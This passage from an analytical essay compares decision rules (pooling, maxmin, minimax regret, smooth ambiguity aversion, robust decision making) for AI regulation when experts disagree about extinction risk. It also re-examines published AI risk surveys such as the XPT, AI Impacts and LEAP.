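Weighting by track record, like the other pooling rules, gives a single probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base AI policy on such a number, whoever produces it. They consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic and conclude that none works for human extinction from AI.

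One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and choosing a different set of past accidents might change their estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending the trend in deaths from AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only current technology.

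Researchers can also calculate a probability from a theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. After participants in the XPT had spent months trying to persuade each other, the AI expert at the 75th percentile still gave a risk at least 100 times as high as the superforecaster at the 25th.

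Even a good track record doesn't justify trusting one person's judgment. To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never reports less than 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

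These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about events that aren't rare, and luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all on events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble AI catastrophe, so the objection still holds.

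Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that bans the open release of AI models owes the companies and users who lose out a better reason than a probability that forecasters can't explain.

### What a decision implies about the risk

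The usual reply is that a government can't avoid taking a view. A government that accepts the example policy's stated cost and effect, judges it by expected cost, and rejects it is in effect treating the risk as below 2%. Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, makes a similar point in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She argues that they must have some model of the risk, and that putting numbers on it would let others check it.

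A reader commenting on their essay makes a similar objection, that forecasts too unreliable to justify restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to limit freedom. That position is coherent, but it comes from their political principle. Unreliable forecasts alone don't favour inaction, and someone who thinks the state's first duty is to protect its citizens could put the burden of proof on AI developers instead.

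Every pooling rule also has the problem that a forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent it. If the forecaster at 1% on the example panel expects strict regulation, and would say 3% without it, her forecast isn't a reason to reject regulation. To evaluate a regulation, a government needs to know what the risk would be if it did nothing.

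### Policies that help on every forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and that help even if the risk is negligible. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues use a formal version of this idea in *Robust Social Decisions* (2016). Someone with a set of probabilities unambiguously prefers one policy to another if the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

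The example policy fails this test, because it is worth having at 10% and 50% but not at 1% or below. If it also produced 2 units of other benefits, such as less fraud, it would pass, because all five forecasters would expect a net gain. The government could then adopt the policy without deciding whose forecast to believe.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list measures they think would help whatever happens with AI, including early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and requirements to report harmful incidents. The general aim is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They also want governments to gather more evidence. They think research could show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, much as new measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would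 hit the Earth.

They have since given resilience an even larger role. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They favour a broad range of defences, not only aligning the models, and write that resilience "must become central". The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that governments have been slow to pay for resilience.

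However, not everything on the 2025 list helps in every case. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and the open release of models, although they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who thought such an AI was likely would probably reject this recommendation, so it depends on a view of the probabilities, even though Narayanan and Kapoor give no number.

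Most proposed restrictions on AI are disputed in the same way, so the test can't settle them. The economist Truman Bewley, who introduced unambiguous preferences, suggested keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability. Under his rule, the same five forecasts would support opposite policies depending on whether the example policy is already law. If it isn't, the government would not adopt it. If an earlier government had adopted it, the current one would keep it, because two of the five forecasters think repeal would be a mistake.

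### Preparing for the worst forecast

Other rules can rank any two policies. The best known is maxmin, which ranks options by their worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald defended a version of it in 1950 for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. The argument for applying it to a set of probabilities starts from a puzzle about bets that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet $100 on the first urn than on the second, whether they are betting on black or on red. No single probability can explain both choices, because black and red from the second urn would both have to be less than 50% likely.

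*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains the choices with a set of probabilities. The maxmin rule finds the lowest expected utility of each option across the set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose someone thinks the chance of black from the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. In the worst case, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth $40, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50, so the rule picks the first urn.

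The rule follows from assumptions about preferences. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options should be at least as happy to let a coin toss decide between them. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever is in it. Another is that mixing the same certain outcome into both options shouldn't change which is better. Together with some standard conditions, these assumptions imply that a person chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the one that is worst for it. The theorem doesn't establish where a government's set should come from.

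If the government uses the example panel's five forecasts, the 50% forecast gives the worst case with or without the policy. At 50%, the expected loss is 500 units without the policy and 452 with it, so a government following maxmin adopts the policy.

This works only if the rule applies to probabilities and not to outcomes. The worst outcome is the catastrophe, which costs 1,000 units without the policy and 1,002 with it. A government that compared worst outcomes would never pay for a precaution that only made a catastrophe less likely.

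The statistician Leonard Savage called the worst-case approach "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951. He objected mainly that it can make evidence irrelevant. The economist Charles Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, gives the example of a planner choosing between an existing treatment with a known success rate and a new one tested in a trial. If the new treatment could be worse, a planner using the worst-case rule keeps the old one, no matter how well the trial goes. A regulator following the same rule might never approve a new AI system, however many tests it passed.

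The example panel can respond to evidence if every forecaster updates, but it responds slowly under maxmin. The forecaster at 50% would fall to the 2% threshold only after seeing evidence 49 times as likely if no catastrophe was coming as if one was. The linear pool starts at 12.2%, so evidence about 7 times as likely would be enough.

A gentler rule, alpha-maxmin, also considers the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a version of it in 1951. The government chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and calculates

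α × worst expected loss + (1 − α) × best expected loss

For the example policy, the best case is the forecast of 0.01%, where the expected loss is 0.1 units without the policy and 2.09 with it. The policy lowers the expected loss by 48 units in the worst case and raises it by 1.99 in the best. It is the better choice when 48α is greater than 1.99(1 − α), or when α is above about 4%, so even a government that leans heavily towards optimism would adopt it.

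Danan and colleagues prove that almost any consistent way of ranking policies that respects unambiguous preferences fits this formula, if α can vary from policy to policy. Ordinary pooling fits it too. On the example panel, the linear pool gives the same results as an α of 24% and the geometric pool the same as an α of 2%, so they fall on opposite sides of the 4% cutoff. The choice of α is meant to express caution rather than a view of how likely the catastrophe is, but in this decision it has the same effect as choosing a pooled probability.

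### Minimizing regret

Savage's alternative to the worst-case rule was minimax regret. An option's regret under a given forecast is how much worse it does than the best available option. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the forecasts is smallest.

If the government adopts the example policy, its largest possible regret is 1.99 units, which occurs if the forecast of 0.01% is right. If it rejects the policy, its largest possible regret is 48 units, which occurs if the forecast of 50% is right. Under minimax regret, the government therefore adopts the policy. With only these two options, the rule is to adopt if the threshold is below the midpoint of the highest and lowest forecasts, which is 25% here, so the three forecasts in between don't affect the decision.

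In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) recommends minimax regret for public policy because an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice whichever possibility turns out to be true. He warns more generally that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. A pooled probability is one such assumption, and minimax regret lets a government decide without it.

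He also shows that when a government can treat people differently, minimax regret often recommends a mixture. Suppose the government could apply the rule to only some AI companies, and both its cost and its benefit were proportional to the share covered. Covering 96% of companies would then minimize the largest regret, at 1.91 units. A mixture makes sense for a medical treatment, where a patient who gets the worse option doesn't harm the others, but it makes less sense for AI if one unregulated company could cause the catastrophe for everyone.

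### Aversion to disagreement

Maxmin and minimax regret both ignore how many forecasters hold each view. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that counts all of them. The government calculates the expected utility of a policy under each forecast, transforms the results with a function φ, and takes a weighted average:

value = *w*₁φ(*u*₁) + *w*₂φ(*u*₂) + … + *w*ₙφ(*u*ₙ)

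The weights represent how plausible the government finds each forecast, and φ represents its attitude to not knowing which is right. If φ is a straight line, the government is neutral about this uncertainty, and the rule is the same as the linear pool. If φ curves so that bad results count disproportionately, the government is averse to this uncertainty.

A simple way to express aversion is to square the expected losses before averaging them. With equal weights, the average of the squares is about 52,020 without the policy and 42,580 with it. The square roots, 228.1 and 206.4, are the certain losses that the government would consider as bad as the uncertain ones. The policy lowers this equivalent loss by 21.7 units, compared with 10.2 for a neutral government. Using the tenth power instead of the square gives a reduction of 40.9, and as the power increases further, the reduction approaches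 maxmin's 48.

If all five forecasters had agreed on 12.2%, the gain would have been 10.2 units with or without squaring. The other 11.5 units come from their disagreement. FEEM, an Italian research foundation, describes a similar effect in a study of climate catastrophes, where greater disagreement among experts justified larger cuts in emissions today.

Someone using the rule still has to decide whom to trust when setting the weights, but with enough aversion, the weights hardly matter. Suppose one forecaster says 50% and everyone else says 0.01%. Under the linear pool, the government adopts the policy if the worried forecaster has at least about 4% of the weight, whereas with squared losses about 0.01% is enough.

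### When the policy gives up benefits

All these rules favor adopting the example policy, except alpha-maxmin with a very low α. A majority vote rejects it by three to two. The rules that keep the forecasts separate give different results once the policy has a larger downside, so someone worried about AI can't assume that they will always favor adoption.

Suppose that if the lowest forecast is right, AI is so safe that regulation would also lose 60 units of benefit, perhaps by delaying medical discoveries. The policy would then produce a net loss of 61.99 units in that case. The other four cases stay the same.

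| Rule | Example policy | Policy that also forgoes 60 units in the lowest-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reject | Reject |
| Maxmin | Adopt | Adopt |
| Alpha-maxmin | Adopt if α is above 4.0% | Adopt if α is above 5.5% |
| Minimax regret | Adopt | Reject |
| Smooth rule with squared losses | Adopt (gain of 21.7) | Adopt (gain of 19.9) |
| Linear pool | Adopt (gain of 10.2) | Reject (loss of 1.8) |

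Minimax regret now rejects the policy, because the largest regret from adopting it, 61.99 units, exceeds the 48 units from rejecting it. Maxmin still accepts it, because the worst expected loss is still 452 with the policy and 500 without it. Maxmin would accept the policy even if it gave up 497 units in the lowest-risk case. Alpha-maxmin is meant to give weight to good cases, but its result barely changes either. With the policy in place, the lowest forecast is no longer the best case, so the formula uses the 0.1% forecast instead and leaves out the 60 units.

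The main argument against AI regulation is that it might delay large benefits. Maxmin can leave those benefits out of the decision, which is a serious problem for using it to weigh the two sides.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Its choice between two options can depend on a third that the government doesn't choose. Suppose the government has just rejected the rule that forgoes 60 units, and someone proposes a much stricter one that would cost 100 units and cut the risk by 40%. If the forecast of 50% is right, the stricter rule has an expected cost of 400 units, so the regret from doing nothing rises to 100. The stricter rule's largest regret is just under 100, when the lowest forecast is right. The milder rule's largest regret is still 61.99, which is now the smallest of the three, so the government adopts the rule it had just rejected.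 A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing extreme measures that nobody expects to pass.

### Who decides which forecasts count

A set of probabilities depends on who is on the panel. Maxmin avoids the problem that copies cause for the linear pool, because adding a thousand copies of an AI model that answers 1% wouldn't change the example panel's range. But it gives one extreme forecaster even more power than the linear pool does. Suppose a rule costs 60 units and cuts the risk by one tenth. A policymaker using maxmin would reject it, because the worst expected loss is 510 units with the rule and 500 without. If someone at 90% joined the panel, the worst expected loss would be 870 units with the rule and 900 without, so the policymaker would adopt it. Adding sceptics could never reverse that decision under maxmin, but enough of them could under the linear pool.

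Danan and colleagues look for principles that would restrict which probabilities a group can use. In one example, the French government considers any probability from 10% to 50% plausible for severe global warming under a certain policy, and the British government any from 40% to 60%. Suppose Europe must prefer one policy to another whenever each government does so under every probability that government considers plausible. If the governments' interests also differ, Europe can then use only the probabilities both find plausible, from 40% to 50%.

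Each member of the example panel gives a different single probability, so this principle would let the government use only one member's forecast and ignore the interests of the rest. A weaker principle applies only when everyone values the possible outcomes in the same way. It allows any weighted average of the probabilities that someone considers plausible, which means 10% to 60% for Europe and 0.01% to 50% for the panel. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that a related principle can conflict with respecting everyone's interests even when everyone shares the same set of plausible probabilities.

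The weaker principle permits both the linear and the geometric pool, so it can't settle the dispute between them. It can also exclude the right answer, as it does for the two doctors who each saw one positive test. Both said 1%, so the principle would require 1%, although their combined evidence supports 9.1%. A government that keeps forecasts separate avoids choosing the wrong pooling rule, but it doesn't combine the evidence that different people hold.

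A compromise is to start from the average, which weights the experts equally, and consider only weightings within a certain distance of it. Athanasoglou and Bosetti (2015) do this with a version of alpha-maxmin in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*. When they applied the method to renewable energy, their results still supported investing more in solar research after they allowed for the experts' disagreement.

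In a simple version of this idea, the government could consider every weighting that gives each member of the example panel at least 10%. The pooled risk would then range from 6.1% to 31.1%. That whole range is above the threshold, so the example policy would pass even the strict test of unambiguous preference, and it would still pass if the minimum weight were lowered to 3.3%. This is useful to a government that can't agree on exact weights but agrees that nobody on the panel should be ignored.

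### Plans that change with the evidence

Someone who follows maxmin may also make a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "black or yellow" has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, while a bet on "red or yellow" might have only a one-third chance, so maxmin chooses the first.

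Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow, which leaves a choice between black and red. There might be no black balls, so the worst-case chance of black is zero. The worst-case chance of red is one third, when all sixty of the other balls are black. A person following maxmin therefore switches to the other bet. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow. The person could have foreseen all this, and would pay in advance to stop themselves from switching.

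A government in this position might announce a long-term AI policy and reverse it after the next report, and companies that expected the reversal would have little reason to comply. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider propose solving this by enlarging the set of probabilities until the plan and the later choice agree. For the urn, this means combining the lowest possible chance of yellow with the lowest possible chance of black among the balls that aren't yellow. The choices become consistent, but only because the person treats an urn with 90 red balls as the worst case, although everyone knows there are only 30.

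A single probability, updated by Bayes' rule, avoids this conflict. That is one of the better reasons to pool forecasts despite their unreliability, at least for policies that will last many years.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, change it to deal with them, and test it again. People can then discuss whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter, without having agreed on a probability at the start.

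Energy researchers have used similar methods. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2022) combined several expert studies of technological change with several models of climate damage. They looked for a set of investment plans that would perform well across the studies and models, rather than recommending a single best plan.

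For the example policy, analysts might vary both the probability of catastrophe and the share of the risk that the rule removes. At a probability of 50%, the rule needs to remove only 0.4% of the risk to be worth its cost. At 10% it needs to remove 2%, and at 1% it needs to remove 20%. At 0.1% or below, even a rule that removed all of the risk would cost more than it saved. Of the three forecasters who oppose the rule, only the one at 1% could therefore come to support a more effective rule at the same price.

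The government could also change when the rule takes effect. In an earlier example, an alarming AI incident had a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Suppose all five forecasters accept those figures, and the government passes a law that imposes the rule, and its cost, only after such an incident. If the rule still removes a tenth of the remaining risk at that point, the expected net gains are:

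| Forecast | Rule now | Rule only after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −1.99 | −0.10 |
| 0.1% | −1.90 | −0.05 |
| 1% | −1.00 | +0.39 |
| 10% | +8.00 | +4.81 |
| 50% | +48.00 | +24.45 |

Three of the five forecasters now expect a gain, so the delayed rule would win a majority vote against doing nothing. The other two expect to lose at most a tenth of a unit, so they have little reason to oppose it. But the two most worried forecasters would give up about half of what they expected to gain from acting immediately, because half of the catastrophes would come without a warning. Better early-warning systems would reduce that loss. If nine in ten catastrophes came after a recognisable incident, and false alarms were no more common, the forecaster at 50% would expect to gain 44 units from the delayed rule.

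## How far the methods differ on published AI risk forecasts

On the example panel, the linear pool is twelve times the geometric pool. In published surveys of AI risk, the gap ranges from almost nothing to roughly tenfold or more. Organisers usually publish a median, sometimes a mean and rarely the individual answers, so readers can apply only one or two of the pooling rules to most surveys. In two cases, though, the published statistics are detailed enough to put limits on a missing figure.

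### Five surveys

The XPT is now mainly a historical baseline, because its participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the experts, so the experts' figure is imprecise.

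That paper's own survey, in October 2023, included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, the median of 2,704 answers was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each participant also received one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the question with no deadline, 10% for the one limited to catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI, and 5% for the one covering the next 100 years.

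Also in 2022, a group of 42 people recruited through online forums where AI risk is often discussed answered questions based on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He had split the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. In this survey, multiplying the six probabilities gives the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity if someone builds human-level AI.

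In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%.

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 (slow progress), and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress).

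In the table, a dagger (†) marks figures calculated from published statistics, and the other figures are as published. "Charted" marks a mean the survey's paper shows on a graph, and a dash means the published summaries give too little detail to calculate a figure. The last column extremizes the geometric pool by multiplying its log-odds by 2.5, which moves it further from 50%.

| Survey and event | Median | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Extremized by 2.5 |
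|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, all participants: extinction from AI by 2100 | 1.0%† | 4% to 8%† | 0.43%† | 1 in 800,000† |
| XPT, superforecasters: same event | 0.38% | – | – | – |
| XPT, AI experts: same event | 3% | – | – | – |
| Six-step survey: disempowerment by out-of-control AI | about 3% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 1 in 30,000† |
| AI researchers, 2023: extremely bad outcome | 5% | 9% | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% | – | – |
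| AI researchers, 2023: same, from loss of control | 10% | charted | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2023: same, within 100 years | 5% | charted | – | – |
| Summit, 2026: extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% | 27% to 35%† | 7% to 17%† |
| LEAP experts, 2026: over 10% of humanity dead by 2100, slow progress | 2% | – | – | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026: same, rapid progress | 10% | – | – | – |

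The Summit's mean, quartiles (14%, 25% and 50%) and lowest and highest answers (5% and 95%) limit its geometric pool to roughly 27% to 35%. Choosing between the linear and geometric pools therefore changes the Summit's risk estimate by a factor of 1.3 at most.

Readers can't combine LEAP's medians for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk, even with an agreed probability for each scenario. The law of total probability applies to each expert's answers, and so to the mean across experts, but the median of the experts' overall risks may differ from the weighted average of the two medians. Progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

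### The XPT forecasts in detail

The figures for the whole XPT rely on *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), in which Grilo reanalysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI. He removed seven answers of exactly zero, converted each remaining forecast into a constant annual risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, and pooled the annual risks. The mean was 0.120% a year, the median 0.0129% and the geometric pool 0.00548%, so the mean was 22 times the geometric pool.

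A constant annual risk of *q* gives a risk by 2100 of

1 − (1 − *q*)⁷⁸

The median converts to 1.0%, and converting each forecast first would give the same median because the conversion keeps the forecasters in the same order. The geometric pool converts to 0.43%, though pooling the original answers directly would give slightly more, about 0.45%.

The formula converts the XPT's mean annual risk of 0.120% into 8.9% by 2100, but this is higher than the true mean because risk by 2100 levels off towards 100% as annual risk rises. For example, if one forecaster gives the highest answer in the data, 3.19% a year or 92% by 2100, and another gives almost zero, their average risk by 2100 is 46%, but converting their average annual risk gives 71%. Grilo also reports that the 95th percentile was 0.593% a year, or 37% by 2100. Together with the median and the highest answer, this puts the mean between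 about 4% and 8%. The linear pool's risk by 2100 is therefore roughly 10 to 18 times the geometric pool's, a somewhat smaller gap than for annual risk.

The 1.0% median for all participants also depends partly on who was recruited. About half were superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. A tournament with twice as many experts would probably have produced a higher figure under every pooling method.

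Pooling also affects how important AI looks compared with other threats. Grilo analysed forecasts of extinction from any cause in the same way. AI's share, calculated by dividing the pooled AI figure by the pooled figure for all causes, is 73% using the mean, 45% using the median and 40% using the geometric pool. A government dividing a fixed budget between AI and other threats could therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same participants' answers. LEAP partly avoids this problem by calculating each expert's ratio before taking the median. That gives AI about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress.

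Extremizing has a much larger effect. Multiplying the XPT's pooled log-odds by 2.5 gives a risk of about one in 800,000 if the log-odds are measured from a starting point of 50%, and 3.7%, about 30,000 times as high, if they are measured from 0.1%. Even with a factor of 1.5, the risk is 0.03% from a starting point of 50% and 0.9% from 0.1%.

### Why the gap is larger in some surveys

Two forecasters are enough to show why the linear and geometric pools separate. Suppose both probabilities are small, and one forecaster's is *k* times a central value *c* while the other's is *c* divided by *k*. The geometric pool is then about *c*, while the linear pool is

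*c* × (*k* + 1/*k*) ÷ 2

Suppose two forecasters give small probabilities, one *k* times a central value and the other the central value divided by *k*. The linear pool is then 1.25 times the geometric pool if *k* is 2, about 5 times if *k* is 10, and about 50 times if *k* is 100. The central value cancels out, so the ratio depends on how far apart the forecasters are in log-odds, not on how worried they are on average. For a large panel whose log-odds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ratio is roughly e^(σ²/2), as long as nearly all the probabilities are small. Raising σ from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 1.6 to 7.4.

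The XPT forecasts are skewed in log-odds, with the low answers much further from the median than the high ones. The median is −4.6, the 95th percentile is −0.5, and the 5th percentile is −13.9, or about one in a million. High answers raise the linear pool to four to eight times the median, while low answers lower the geometric pool to less than half of it. At the Summit, nobody answered below 5%, so there was no long tail of low answers to lower the geometric pool.

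A single forecaster can account for much of the linear pool. The XPT forecaster who put the risk at 92% adds 0.6 percentage points to the average of 156 non-zero answers, which is more than the entire geometric pool. The effect is even stronger for extinction from natural causes other than disease, where one answer accounts for about 70% of the annual mean and Grilo's highest pooled figure is 179 times his lowest. The answers on AI cover a wider range, but no single answer makes up as large a share of the mean.

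The choice between the mean and the median can also change whether concern appears to be falling. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome (the linear pool) fell by more than a third, from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The second survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

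### What to do with zeros

If the seven zeros stay in the XPT data, the geometric pool is 0%. Dropping them gives 0.43%. Grilo considers a forecast of exactly zero unreasonable, but supposes that the seven forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. If so, dropping the zeros discards seven of the most optimistic forecasts. Replacing each zero with the lowest non-zero answer, about one in 100 billion, would be closer to what the forecasters meant, and it lowers the geometric pool to 0.18%. Dropping the zeros also gives the experts more weight in the panel, because six of the seven forecasters were superforecasters. Keeping the zeros lowers the linear pool by only 4% of its value.

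The studies of geopolitical forecasting had no answers between 0% and 1%. Applying the same 1% minimum here would raise at least half of the XPT answers to 1%. The geometric pool would then be above 1%, more than twice the 0.43% calculated from the published answers.

Researchers analysing the 2023 survey would face the same problem. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that many entries of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and that this hardly affects the median or the mean. It would greatly affect a geometric pool. If a tenth of respondents had answered zero, replacing those answers with one in a million instead of 1% would lower the pool's odds by a factor of 2.5.

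### Multiplying six uncertain steps

The six-step survey shows how a wide spread can arise even when most individual answers are moderate. The analysis replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, then drew one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six numbers. After 5,000 repetitions, the linear pool of the results was 9.65% and the geometric pool was 1.6%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%.

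Each extra step widens the relative gap between the methods. Suppose half the respondents give every step 30% and the other half give every step 90%. For one step, the arithmetic mean is 60% and the geometric mean of the probabilities is 52%. Multiplied across six steps, these become 4.7% and 2.0%. One very low answer can make the whole product tiny, and a high answer on another step can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

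The geometric figure also depends on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after the steps are multiplied. Averaging the log-odds for each step and then multiplying the six results gives 18.7%, almost twelve times the 1.6% from multiplying first. Most answers to the individual steps were above 50%, where averaging log-odds tends to give a higher result than averaging probabilities. The order made almost no difference to the linear pool, which was 9.74% when the averaging came first.

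Drawing each step from a different person is also a problem because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead, and then taking the geometric pool, gives 2.3%. Removing the most extreme tenth of answers to each step had a much larger effect, raising the geometric pool of the simulated risks to around 7%. When asked directly, almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%.

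A more basic problem is that the argument for treating 1.6% as the community's true estimate conflicts with its own interpretation of the 5,000 results. It treats them as possible worlds, one of which is ours, and 7.6% of them have a risk above 35%. If we have a 7.6% chance of living in one of those worlds, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. Under this interpretation, the law of total probability requires the linear pool of 9.65%. The 1.6% figure makes sense only if the 5,000 results are imaginary experts whose evidence should be averaged, but it is odd to treat a combination of six people's answers as an expert.

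The simulation is still useful for showing how uncertain the six-step estimate is. It also shows that a government can't use a geometric pool of a multi-step forecast without knowing whether the analyst first multiplied the probabilities of the steps or averaged the experts' forecasts.

### Pooling compared with other choices

Survey organisers make several decisions before anyone pools the answers. The table compares the effects of some of these decisions with the effect of the pooling rule. Each factor is the higher figure divided by the lower one.

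| Choice | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or geometric pool | XPT, all participants | about 10 to 18 |
| Mean or median | Summit | 1.4 |
| Starting point when extremizing by 2.5 | XPT, 0.1% or 50% | about 30,000 |
| Treatment of zeros | XPT geometric pool, zeros dropped or replaced with the lowest non-zero answer | 2.3 |
| Who answers | XPT medians, AI experts or superforecasters | 8 |
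| Definition of the event | XPT superforecasters, over a tenth of humanity dead or extinction | 6 |
| Assumed speed of progress | LEAP experts, rapid or slow | 5 |
| Question format | US public, percentages or "1 in X" | about 600,000 |

Grilo concludes that a forecaster's optimism or pessimism matters much more than the pooling rule. For extinction from AI, the annual risk at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the risk at the 5th, while his pooled figures differ by a factor of 22. But the first ratio compares individual forecasters, and a government that consults a panel doesn't have to choose between its most and least worried members. The gap between group medians is a fairer comparison, and in the XPT it is smaller than the gap between the linear and geometric pools.

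### Who answers

The groups' forecasts differ more across surveys than within the XPT. The Summit's median was 66 times that of the XPT superforecasters, although the Summit question covered disempowerment and causes other than AI. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, none of the 44 answers was below 1.9%, and the median, linear pool and geometric pool all fell between about 20% and 40%. The pooling rule matters much less when organisers consult only people who already think the risk is substantial, because such a group has no tiny probabilities to pool.

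Agreement between pooling rules is therefore a poor sign of reliability. The rules agree well on the Summit's forecasts, but its organisers warn that the attendees probably lean toward people who had already concluded these risks deserve attention. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and objected that these invitees had been reading widely shared memos about the survey's topics. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

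Dropout is another source of selection. In the XPT, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for high risk. This is plausible, but nobody measured the participants' personalities. The tournament's short-run scores don't show which group to trust either.

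The survey of AI researchers is better protected against this kind of bias. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% responded, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and concern about AI risk is unlikely to have led them to take part.

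These checks can't show what the other 85% think, but they make it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the median. They are less reassuring about the mean, because a minority with very high answers can raise it without affecting the median. Some of the measured bias lowers the estimates, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

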